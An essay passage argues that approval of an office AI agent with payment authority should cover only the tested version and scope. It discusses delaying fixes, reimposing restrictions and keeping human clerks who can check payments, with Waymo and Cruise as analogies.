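Once the office agent has full authority over payments, the approval should cover only that version, doing that job, within the limits tested. If the developer replaces the model or the office lets the agent negotiate with suppliers, the approval lapses and the procedure starts again. The office can still use its test cases and its log of the agent's errors, and it may be able to argue that the agent is no worse than before on the parts that stayed the same.

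The most serious objection to this rule is that it can delay repairs. Suppose the developer discovers that a new kind of forged invoice fools the agent. If the corrected version needs eight weeks of trials, criminals can exploit the old one in the meantime. But an immediate repair can fail, as Waymo's first fix for school buses apparently did, or break something that used to work.

The office needs no new evidence to reimpose a restriction, so it can send the agent back to drafting payments on the day it learns of the forgeries, while the corrected version goes through its trials. If even drafting is unsafe, the developer could install the correction at once under a temporary approval that expires after, say, 30 days unless the new version passes.

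The office can do this only if it still has a clerk who knows how to check a payment. After two years of the agent sending every payment itself, the office may not have one. California could put drivers back into Cruise's cars because they still had steering wheels, but a regulator can't do the same with a Cybercab, which has none. Anyone approving a successor should therefore check whether the old arrangement will remain available, and ask for stronger evidence if it won't.
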